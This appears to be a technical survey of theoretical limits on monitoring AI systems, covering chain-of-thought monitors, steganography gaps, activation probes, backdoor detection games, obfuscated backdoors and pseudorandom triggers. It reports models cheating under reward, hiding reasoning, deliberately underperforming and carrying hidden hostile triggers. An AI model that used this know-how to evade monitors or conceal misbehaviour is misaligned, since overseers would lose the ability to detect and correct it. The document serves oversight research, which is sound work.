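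Without the reward for convincing the monitor, the model cheated in 99 per cent of its answers, and the monitor was still right only 32 per cent of the time. The researchers then restored that reward and added another for reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Cheating fell to about 1 per cent, and the monitor's accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The drop in cheating is an improvement, but the higher accuracy is little evidence of the monitor's skill, since always answering "not cheating" would by then have been right about 99 per cent of the time.

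### Misreading the model and misjudging its output

The misspecification error has two sources, and it can't exceed their sum:

ε ≤ E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)].

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the first term the information gap, which is large when the monitor predicts the wrong output from the reasoning. They call the second term the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if shown it directly.

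The proof of the inequality compares the two monitors' joint probabilities for the output and the property. The divergence between these is exactly the sum of the two terms. Ignoring the output and comparing only the probabilities for the property can't increase the divergence.

Suppose that after some reasoning the model cheats with probability 0.6, and the monitor estimates this probability at 0.7. The information gap is then 0.023 nats. If the monitor, when shown the code, would give the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, the elicitation error is 0.105 nats. Together they allow a loss of up to 51 points. But the two mistakes partly cancel, so the monitor assigns cheating an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, close to the true 0.6. The actual misspecification error is 0.008 nats, which allows a loss of up to 12.5 points. The actual loss is zero, since both monitors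 answer "cheating".

An overseer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the model better, or by training one on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. It can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable judge, more computation or clearer instructions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current language models, because these models have little ability to hide their reasoning in a form others can't read. Their examples include monitors that were misled by a rationalisation and monitors that followed instructions planted in the text.

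A separate theorem and experiment support this expectation. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, considers monitors that read one transcript at a time, where half of the transcripts come from violations. No such monitor can have an accuracy above

½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that violations and clean runs assign to any one set of transcripts. With a TV of 0.2, for instance, the limit is 60 per cent. The limit is exact: a monitor reaches it by flagging each transcript that violations produce more often than clean runs do.

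If an overseer's monitors all belong to some limited class V, let TV_V be the same distance measured only over the sets of transcripts that such monitors can flag. The shortfall of one monitor from perfect accuracy is then

(½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV_V) + (½ + ½ TV_V − accuracy).

The terms measure what the transcript doesn't reveal, what it reveals only to monitors outside the class, and what this monitor could have used but didn't.

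To measure the last of these, Xu tested nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In each transcript, an assistant told a user a personal detail, which in half the transcripts belonged to someone else. When Xu drew both people's details from the same distribution, TV was 0, and the models scored about 50 per cent, the best possible score. When the leaked detail was of an obviously wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, TV was 1. In that case, a 20-line program caught every leak with no false alarms, but the models averaged only 61 per cent.

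These models had certainly learned what an address looks like, so Xu attributes the whole shortfall to the last term. Instructing them to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 59 to 84 per cent. More capable models showed no detectable advantage, but with nine models, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

### Using the model as its own monitor

If the monitor uses the watched model itself to predict the output, then q = π and the information gap is zero. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Asa Cooper Stickland and Tomek Korbak, in which a model trained to obscure its reasoning was its own best monitor. Unlike the model, an outside monitor has to guess what the reasoning will lead to.

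The elicitation error remains, because correctly predicting an output doesn't show whether it is harmful, and a model may judge harmfulness badly or withhold its judgment.

If the overseer doesn't trust the model, how the model takes part matters a great deal. The overseer can restart it many times from the same prompt and reasoning, collect the outputs and give them to a trusted judge. This removes the information gap without requiring the model to be honest, because the model only does what it would have done anyway. However, this method requires many extra runs, and the judge may be too weak to recognise what is wrong with the outputs.

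Asking the model for a verdict takes less computation, but v is then whatever the model reports, and the theorem does not ensure that the report is close to the truth. Suppose a model misbehaves in 11 per cent of cases, and each time reports a 1 per cent probability that it has misbehaved. Each such report adds 4.6 nats of error. The average error over all cases is then at least 0.5 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing, and this monitor catches no misbehaviour.

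### Carrying the bound over to activations

An ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as an ideal monitor that reads only the reasoning, because the property being monitored depends on the output. Real monitors sometimes do better with the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues explain this with V-information, arguing that a limited monitor may find something spelled out in the reasoning that it would struggle to work out from the finished code.

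In an appendix they add activations to their model. If A stands for the activations, an ideal monitor that reads them along with the prompt and the reasoning gains at most

√(2 I(Y; A | X, Z))

over one that reads only the text. Their paper stops at this inequality. The next step is not theirs, but it needs only one further fact about how transformers work.

Let T be the full transcript, including the prompt, the reasoning and the output, and let W be the network's weights. In an ordinary language model, chance enters only when the model picks the next token, and the transcript records every token it picked. Running the same transcript through the same weights therefore produces the same activations. Given T and W, nothing about A remains uncertain:

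H(A | T, W) = 0.

Mutual information can't exceed this entropy, so

0 ≤ I(Y; A | T, W) ≤ H(A | T, W) = 0,

and the gain is at most √(2 × 0) = 0. An observer with unlimited computation who has the full transcript and the weights learns nothing more from the activations.

The activation bound holds for any property Y. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues caution that their causal model may not fit properties of the model's internal process, as opposed to its output. But the proof of the bound doesn't use that causal model, so the bound also covers properties such as whether a hint swayed an answer.

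The equality requires a complete transcript. If the overseer can't see a system prompt or some hidden reasoning, the activations may carry information about the missing text. They may also carry extra information if someone altered them during the run. Small rounding differences between runs can make the equality inexact, but they seem to matter little in practice. When Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt a model's stored computation by replaying the exact tokens, their monitors performed almost identically on the rebuilt version.

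The whole value of activations to an overseer with the transcript and the weights is therefore computational. They can still hold a great deal of usable information for a limited reader, so that

I_V(A → Y | T) > 0 even though I(Y; A | T, W) = 0.

Whether activations help an overseer depends on what it could already compute from the transcript. Rebuilding the activations takes only one more pass through the network. If V already contains programs that run the network on the transcript and apply a probe to the result, supplying the activations adds nothing. A claim that activations help therefore means that they help compared with reading the text without running the network.

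Weak monitors have no general guarantee of success. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside the model works for every model. Having the weights doesn't remove the difficulty, since inspecting them can also be computationally hard.

### Comparing what two readers gain from one signal

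The same activations or text can be very useful to one reader and useless to another. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. The aim is to detect steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, in a model's reasoning without first having to know what innocent reasoning looks like.

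They begin by replacing log loss with any score the overseer cares about. Let u(y, c) be the value of giving response c when the truth is y. For a family V of readers, the best achievable average score is

U_V(Y | X) = sup E[u(Y, d(X))]

without the signal Z, and

U_V(Y | X, Z) = sup E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

with it. Here d ranges over the readers in V. Generalised V-information is the improvement:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

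If the response is a set of probabilities and u is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, this quantity is ordinary conditional V-information. If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity is the gain in accuracy.

The measure then compares two readers. The receiver may know how to decode the signal, and the sentinel is a trusted reader that doesn't have this knowledge. The steganographic gap is

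Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel,

and dividing it by I_receiver gives the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel misses. Suppose both readers can answer a yes-or-no question half of the time without the signal. With the signal, the receiver is right 90 per cent of the time and the sentinel 60. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the sentinel misses 75 per cent of the receiver's gain.

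The same formulas apply to probes. In the exclusive-or example, a probe with a hidden layer gains 50 points of accuracy and the best linear probe gains 25. The linear probe misses half of the gain in accuracy and all of the gain in bits.

In one experiment, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips and to write its reasoning in a private form. The reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 points. A version of the model with partial knowledge of the private form gained 37 points from the same text, and a version with no knowledge of it gained about 4.

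They also tested whether more computation helps a sentinel by letting two language models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, reason for longer about similar text before answering. As the reasoning limit increased, the gap shrank and the sentinels more often worked out explicitly what the private terms meant. The text contained no more Shannon information than before, so the improvement came from the sentinels' extra computation.

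A stronger model can be a worse sentinel. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to obscure its reasoning, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered.

A weak sentinel can produce a negative gap. If its accuracy rises from 40 to 85 per cent while the receiver's rises from 80 to 95, the sentinel gains 30 points more than the receiver but is still less accurate. The 3-billion-parameter sentinel showed this pattern in another experiment, with text that was mostly or entirely plain.

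### When the gap is wrong

In an appendix, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that the gap can be zero even when the signal contains hidden information. The simplest case is information irrelevant to the auditor's question, such as a watermark that identifies the company behind a model. They accept this because they designed the measure to find hidden information that changes decisions.

A more worrying case is information that is useless during the audit but becomes useful in deployment, when the receiver learns a further fact, which could be as simple as whether the model is being tested. The gap is positive if the audit includes that fact and zero otherwise.

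They also prove that for any finite list of audit questions, some signal has a zero gap on every question in the list and a positive gap on a question outside it. Adding questions can reduce the hidden information that the audit misses, but no finite list eliminates it. The proof uses a specially constructed signal, so it doesn't show that models in use produce such signals.

The gap is also hard to estimate in practice because the formulas use the best reader in each family, while an auditor can measure only the performance that a prompt elicits. A poorly prompted sentinel can create a false alarm, and a receiver that deliberately underperforms can hide a real gap.

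The gap can also be positive when nobody has hidden anything, simply because the sentinel is weak. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the signal be Y plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A receiver that answers "1" whenever the signal is above ½ is right 69 per cent of the time, while a sentinel that must always give the same answer is right 50 per cent of the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

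For the same reason, a difference between two probes is not evidence that a network conceals anything. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several sentinels of different ability. If even capable sentinels gain much less than the receiver, deliberate encoding becomes a more likely explanation.

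## Theorems on inspecting a network from the inside

An overseer with a network's weights can run the network on any input, record every activation and trace how the network computed each one. The bounds on text monitors apply only to overseers that read just the model's text. How much the extra access helps depends on how long the overseer can compute.

Theorems on this subject usually limit the overseer to polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ for a problem that takes n bits to write down. An overseer can run a network once and record its activations within this limit, but it can't try every possible input, because a 125-character prompt takes up 1,000 bits and there are about 10³⁰¹ different 1,000-bit strings. The limit is generous, since it also allows n¹⁰ steps, which would be far too many to run in practice.

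### Judging a model and judging an input

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on special inputs, called triggers, and normally on nearly all others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well throughout training but badly when it encounters some rare cue. An overseer might ask whether a model has a backdoor, or whether an input the model has just received is a trigger.

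Inspecting a network is hard when the overseer has no particular input to look at. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in some kinds of model, and no polynomial-time observer can detect them, even with all the weights. It is also hard to answer ordinary questions about a network's behaviour on all inputs, such as whether it is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies this question as coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every network.

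Judging a given input is never harder than judging the model alone, because a method that recognises backdoored models can ignore the input. It can be much easier, because the overseer doesn't have to search for the trigger and can watch what the network does on that input.

### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues turn the easier problem into a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game takes n bits, returns 0 or 1, and belongs to a fixed class F, such as all networks of a given size.

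1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
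5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also if the f* it receives breaks the rules.

The defender gets the complete description of one function, so it can compute every activation. It also gets the input and as many further random inputs as it likes, labelled by the function it received, but it never sees the other function. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

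Detection would be impossible for some very simple classes if the attacker could choose the trigger. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could pick x* at random, let f output 1 on x*, and let f* output 1 on some other random input instead. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no amount of computation would help.

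Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is drawn. If inputs are 30 random bits, the trigger is almost never the one input where f outputs 1, so f almost always outputs 0 on the trigger and f* has to output 1 there. A defender that rejects whenever the function outputs 1 is wrong in about one in a billion games.

### Unlimited computation

How well an unlimited defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d such that, on some set of d inputs, functions in the class can produce all 2^d patterns of 0s and 1s. Linear classifiers on two activations can produce every pattern on three suitable points but not on any set of four, which is why they could not compute the exclusive-or. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and with 4,096 activations it is 4,097.

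Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ(d·ε) is a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of d·ε. Detection therefore becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and for ε near or above 1/d there may be no method better than guessing.

The proof uses a learning algorithm and a vote. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gave a method that takes m − 1 labelled examples of any function in the class and predicts the function's value on one more random input, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender draws examples labelled by the function it received, predicts the value on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's output. If the function is clean, the two usually agree. If it is backdoored, its labels are still right on nearly all inputs, so the prediction usually matches the original function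 and differs from the backdoored function's output.

A wrong label in a sample could spoil the prediction, so the defender keeps the samples small. With the sample size m set just above 1/(5ε), each sample has at most a 20 per cent chance of containing a wrong label. The defender repeats the prediction with many independent samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions contradict the output.

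For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, d·ε is 0.001 and m is about 200,000. A clean function loses the vote with probability at most 2d/m, or 1 per cent. A backdoored function goes undetected with probability at most 4d/m, or 2 per cent, plus a term that is below 0.005 per cent with 2,000 votes. The defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of games. A matching attack limits every defender to about 99.95 per cent. The attacker picks 999 inputs on which functions in the class can take any pattern of values, gives each input a probability of one in a million, and sets the function's values there at random. In about one game in a thousand, the trigger is one of these inputs. The attacker then flips the value at that input, and the altered function looks as random as the original.

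This defender never looks inside the function. It only runs it, and by the theorem no other method can do better by more than a constant factor in the failure rate. So with unlimited time, access to the weights adds little to the guarantee for the class as a whole. (Christiano and colleagues get nearly the same bound by picking a random function close to the one received and checking whether the two agree on the suspicious input.)

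The bound is weaker for large models. VC dimension can grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a class of networks with a billion weights, the guarantee may apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The prediction method also takes exponential time.

### Detection in polynomial time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is below some threshold that shrinks only polynomially in n and 1/δ. They compare this with a standard definition of learnability, efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an algorithm running in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β can use labelled examples to produce, with probability at least 1 − β, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction α of new inputs.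 The same algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs and every function in the class.

Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner in place of the slow prediction method. To win 99 per cent of games, for example, the defender sets both α and β to about 0.0008 and takes about 920 votes. Each prediction is then wrong with probability at most 1/600 when the labels are right, and the vote's failure probabilities add up to at most 1 per cent.

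The converse fails, at least when all programs can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of functions that read their values from separate parts of this table, so no efficient learner can predict them. Any two of these functions also disagree on about half of all inputs, which makes the defence trivial because the attacker has no valid f* to choose. To fix this, a variant lets each function's description specify one input and override the value there. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, and the defender can catch it by checking whether the description specifies the given input, even though the class still can't be learned efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without the random table, but they don't have a natural example.

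Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, even with inside access, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and the class is rich enough to include every computation that a polynomial-time program can do on inputs of a given length. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size was the original. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

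Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender wins noticeably more than half of its games, even if the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. An unlimited defender would almost never lose. For example, a circuit described by 10,000 bits comes from a class of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, so the VC dimension is at most 10,000. If inputs have 100 bits, the voting method then fails with probability about 10⁻²⁵.

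The theorem also applies to neural networks of polynomial size, because they can simulate the gates. For bits a and b, a ReLU unit that computes a + b − 1 acts as AND, and 1 − a acts as NOT. Any efficient probe, together with the network run that supplies its activations, is a polynomial-time defender. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient universal probe for this task, however great its capacity, even though the activations contain all the information that the unlimited defender uses.

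### A defence that reads the mechanism

Detection can be much easier when a computation has a simple structure, such as a decision tree. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, with each bit's value determining which to read next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that for trees with polynomially many leaves and uniformly random inputs, the defender needs to evaluate the tree only once. It follows the given input to its leaf and rejects if the leaf is too deep.

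Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 10⁻¹². If the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one, then at most k + k* bits determine both paths. Every input that shares those bits gets the same two conflicting outputs, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. That fraction can't exceed ε, so k + k* must be at least 40, and at least one of the two depths must be 20 or more.

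The original tree has at most 1,000 leaves at depth 20 or more, and a random input reaches each with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches one of them less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The same bound holds for the trigger, since the attacker chose the original tree without knowing it. The long path is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree. A defender that rejects when the input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more wins more than 99.9 per cent of its games. Without a particular input, the depth of the leaves would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean tree can also have deep leaves.

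Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also caution about extending it to other computations, using an example found by Thomas Read. The formula "the last two bits are both 1" has a backdoored version that differs only on one trigger input, all 1s followed by a 0. Read wrote the backdoored formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives every combination of its input values at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that checks each gate separately for unusual activity would therefore detect nothing odd about the trigger. Rewriting the formula first would expose the backdoor, because an equivalent version contains a part that outputs 1 only if every bit before the last is 1, which almost never happens by chance.

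### Can a complex trigger hide from every efficient probe?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims that no polynomial-time probe can detect misbehaviour with a sufficiently complex trigger, meaning one that depends on a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can tell it from a random function, even by querying it. The model uses this function to compute a bit t for each input x, which is 1 for about half of all inputs, and misbehaves exactly when t = 1.

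In the main theorem, Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can query the model and then produce a rule that predicts t on fresh inputs noticeably better than chance. Suppose an algorithm did produce a rule with 60 per cent accuracy. Someone could then run the algorithm against a simulated model whose trigger bits come from an unknown source, either the pseudorandom function or a truly random one. If the source were truly random, the bits for fresh inputs would be random and independent of the rule, so its accuracy would be about 50 per cent. Measuring the accuracy would therefore reveal the source, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

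Haralambiev then extends the result to linear probes on the model's activations, arguing that the activations are computable from the input in polynomial time, so the network and the probe together form just another rule for predicting t. This step fails because computing the activations requires the weights, which contain the key. The theorem covers rules that have to predict t without the key, but the probe uses the results of a computation that had it. Someone who could only query the unknown source in the proof could not produce the activations that the probe needs.

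A simple network is a counterexample to the extension. It computes t, stores it as one of its activations, and then behaves in a way that depends on t. Its activations are computable in polynomial time, and a linear probe trained on a modest number of labelled examples can read t without error.

The trigger has to show up somewhere even if no single activation stores it, because the model acts on it. Suppose a language model starts its reply with "Sure" when t = 0 and "No" when t = 1. In a standard transformer, the relative probability of these two tokens comes from a weighted sum of the final layer's activations h (after normalisation):

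ln [p(No) / p(Sure)] = (u_No − u_Sure) · h,

where the two u's are the network's own output weights for the tokens. The sum is positive exactly when "No" is likelier. So a linear probe with weights u_No − u_Sure detects the trigger perfectly, and it doesn't even need training. This is a modest success, since an overseer could have waited one token and read the reply.

Haralambiev partly concedes the gap in an appendix note that treats the trigger's computation as a black box. There, Haralambiev says that a result about the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation and leaves this as a conjecture. Obfuscation might hide the trigger in the middle layers, but the final layer would still reveal what the model is about to output.

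Christiano and colleagues' impossibility result still holds despite this objection, because their defender sees whether the function outputs 0 or 1 but doesn't know which is correct. An overseer can recognise an insult by reading a model's reply, but can't tell from the word "approved" that the model should have rejected a piece of code.

Haralambiev's claim holds only as a limit on prediction. An overseer who has only the prompt and a record of past behaviour can't predict a pseudorandom trigger before the model runs. The same holds for a probe on early layers whose activations don't depend on the key. The proof assumes that half of all inputs are triggers, so a handful of test prompts would show that the model misbehaves, but not when it will do so next.

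The paper's experiments don't test the theorem, because their trigger, any question about losing weight, is easy to recognise from the prompt. Haralambiev used probes calibrated on general questions about honesty and danger. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, they flagged 96 per cent of cases from a version that gave bluntly hostile replies. They flagged only 21 per cent from a version whose written reasoning presented its hostility as protecting the user, and 33 per cent from the harmless original. The probes missed the second version, but they were built to detect dishonesty, so their failure doesn't show that every efficient probe would fail.

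### Finding the neurons responsible

An overseer may also want to know which part of a network produces a behaviour. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit: a subset of the network's neurons and their connections (not a Boolean circuit). *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the computational complexity of many versions of the search for circuits in MLPs, such as those inside transformers.

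Many versions of the problem are NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding solutions would give one for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, because a network of only 100 neurons has about 17 trillion subsets of 10 neurons.

| Question about a network's output on given inputs | Difficulty |
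|---|---|
| Can some set of at most k neurons reproduce the output on its own? | NP-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can copying at most k neurons' activations from another input bring over its output? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete, but feasible if the set is small |
| Which neurons are active on every input in one list and on none in another? | Polynomial time |
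| Which circuit reproduces the output and fails without one identified neuron? | Polynomial time |

The first three searches remain hard even when the network is shallow, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. They suggest that this partly explains why a circuit can match a model on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

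The problem in the last row of the table is easy because the search can stop early. An algorithm can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit works and needs that neuron, although many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes components when doing so has little effect, works in much the same way. Such methods can find useful circuits, but not necessarily the smallest ones.

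An overseer can find it much easier to detect that a property is readable than to find the smallest mechanism behind it. Training a linear probe with log loss is a convex problem, which computers solve efficiently, and checking neurons one by one against lists of examples is also fast. Researchers can translate the NP-complete questions into logic problems that existing solvers often handle well in practice, though without a guarantee.

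### The no-coincidence conjecture

These hardness results concern the worst network in a class. *A computational no-coincidence principle* is instead about whether surprising behaviour always leaves some structure that an efficient checker could recognise. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors, and builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

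The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and if the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of violating P. The chance of no violation is then about

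(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs would produce 1,024 violations on average, and the chance of no violations is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and advice of polynomial length. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. If the checker were required never to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Because the checker is allowed some mistakes, the advice can be a good explanation without being a proof.

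In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. A coincidence is only surprising against a background of nearly random behaviour, so they ask which untrained networks behave that way. They show that, with suitably scaled random weights, a network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent with depth if its activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU shifted down by about 0.4. With ordinary ReLU, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth. The surprising property they propose for networks that meet the condition is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

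They would take a proof of the conjecture as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and they would expect to find some inside AI models. But even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that the advice exists. An overseer would still have to find it, which could be as hard as the searches in the table above.

### Networks found by ordinary training

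A hardness theorem proves that no efficient method works on every network in a class, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the difficult ones. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

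The overseer may also have information that the defender in these theorems lacks. The defender sees only the finished function, while a developer has the training data and can save the weights at every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender could easily detect even their obfuscated backdoor if given the secret key used to build it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use information from training by recording structure as it is added to the weights, then using the record to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the step that identifies and uses structure.

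The encouraging theorems are no easier to apply to trained networks. They assume a trigger that is random relative to the original function, whereas a cue that sets off bad behaviour in a trained model arises from its architecture and data. The voting defence has a further weakness here because it learns a replacement function from examples, and a similar learning process may have produced the bad behaviour. To learn whether a probe that finds nothing in a trained network would have caught a hidden trigger, researchers therefore have to test it on networks where they already know what is there to find.

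## Probing experiments with random labels

A probe can also make the opposite mistake of finding a property that the network never computed. Researchers check for this by training probes on labels they assign at random. The network can't have computed labels made up after its training, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself.

### How a probe can do the network's work

Suppose a network's activations record which word it is reading and nothing about grammar. A probe with enough capacity can still tell nouns from verbs by learning each word's usual label. Most English words almost always have the same part of speech, so this works on new sentences too. Someone who saw only the probe's score might wrongly conclude that the network sorts words by grammar.

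A strong enough probe can learn any property of the input, provided the activations identify the input. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that they do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, the standard transformers that generate text produce different vectors at the last token for different prompts. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's warning that such a probe can learn any task therefore applies to these models.

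Identifying the input can still be hard in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with identical vectors, but the closest vectors can be much closer together when the prompts are long or the model's numbers are heavily rounded to save memory.

### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. Their main experiment uses 45 part-of-speech tags. They draw one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary, in roughly the proportions of the real data, and give it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb and "the" as a plural noun. The probe can then predict the labels in new sentences only by recognising words and memorising their tags, and it has to guess for words that did not occur in training.

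In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted the evidence available to the model into three classes with 69 to 91 per cent accuracy. After the researchers shuffled all the labels, average accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance. Any probe would fall to chance here, however well it can memorise, because shuffled training labels don't help it predict the test labels. Shuffling can catch a faulty evaluation, such as one that scores a probe on its own training examples, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

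Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated collection of English text. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The control task for this randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for finding these links is bilinear: it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

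| Task and probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real part-of-speech tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe provides stronger evidence because it did just as well on the real tags with much less ability to memorise. But it still scored 71.2 per cent on the random tags, so even the simplest probe in common use can memorise a lot.

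The choice between a bilinear probe and one with a hidden layer is harder on the dependency task. The hidden layer adds 3.3 points of accuracy on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. The control task can't show how much of the gain comes from such information and how much from memorising.

### What reduced memorisation and what did not

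Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restraining their probes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well for parts of speech, cutting accuracy on random tags from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent but accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. They conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large. Limiting the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, which forces it to use fewer combinations of activations, also helped.

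Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. On the dependency task, it reduced accuracy on the real labels too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for that task. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, though that probe's accuracy on the real labels fell from 92.3 to 90.5 per cent.

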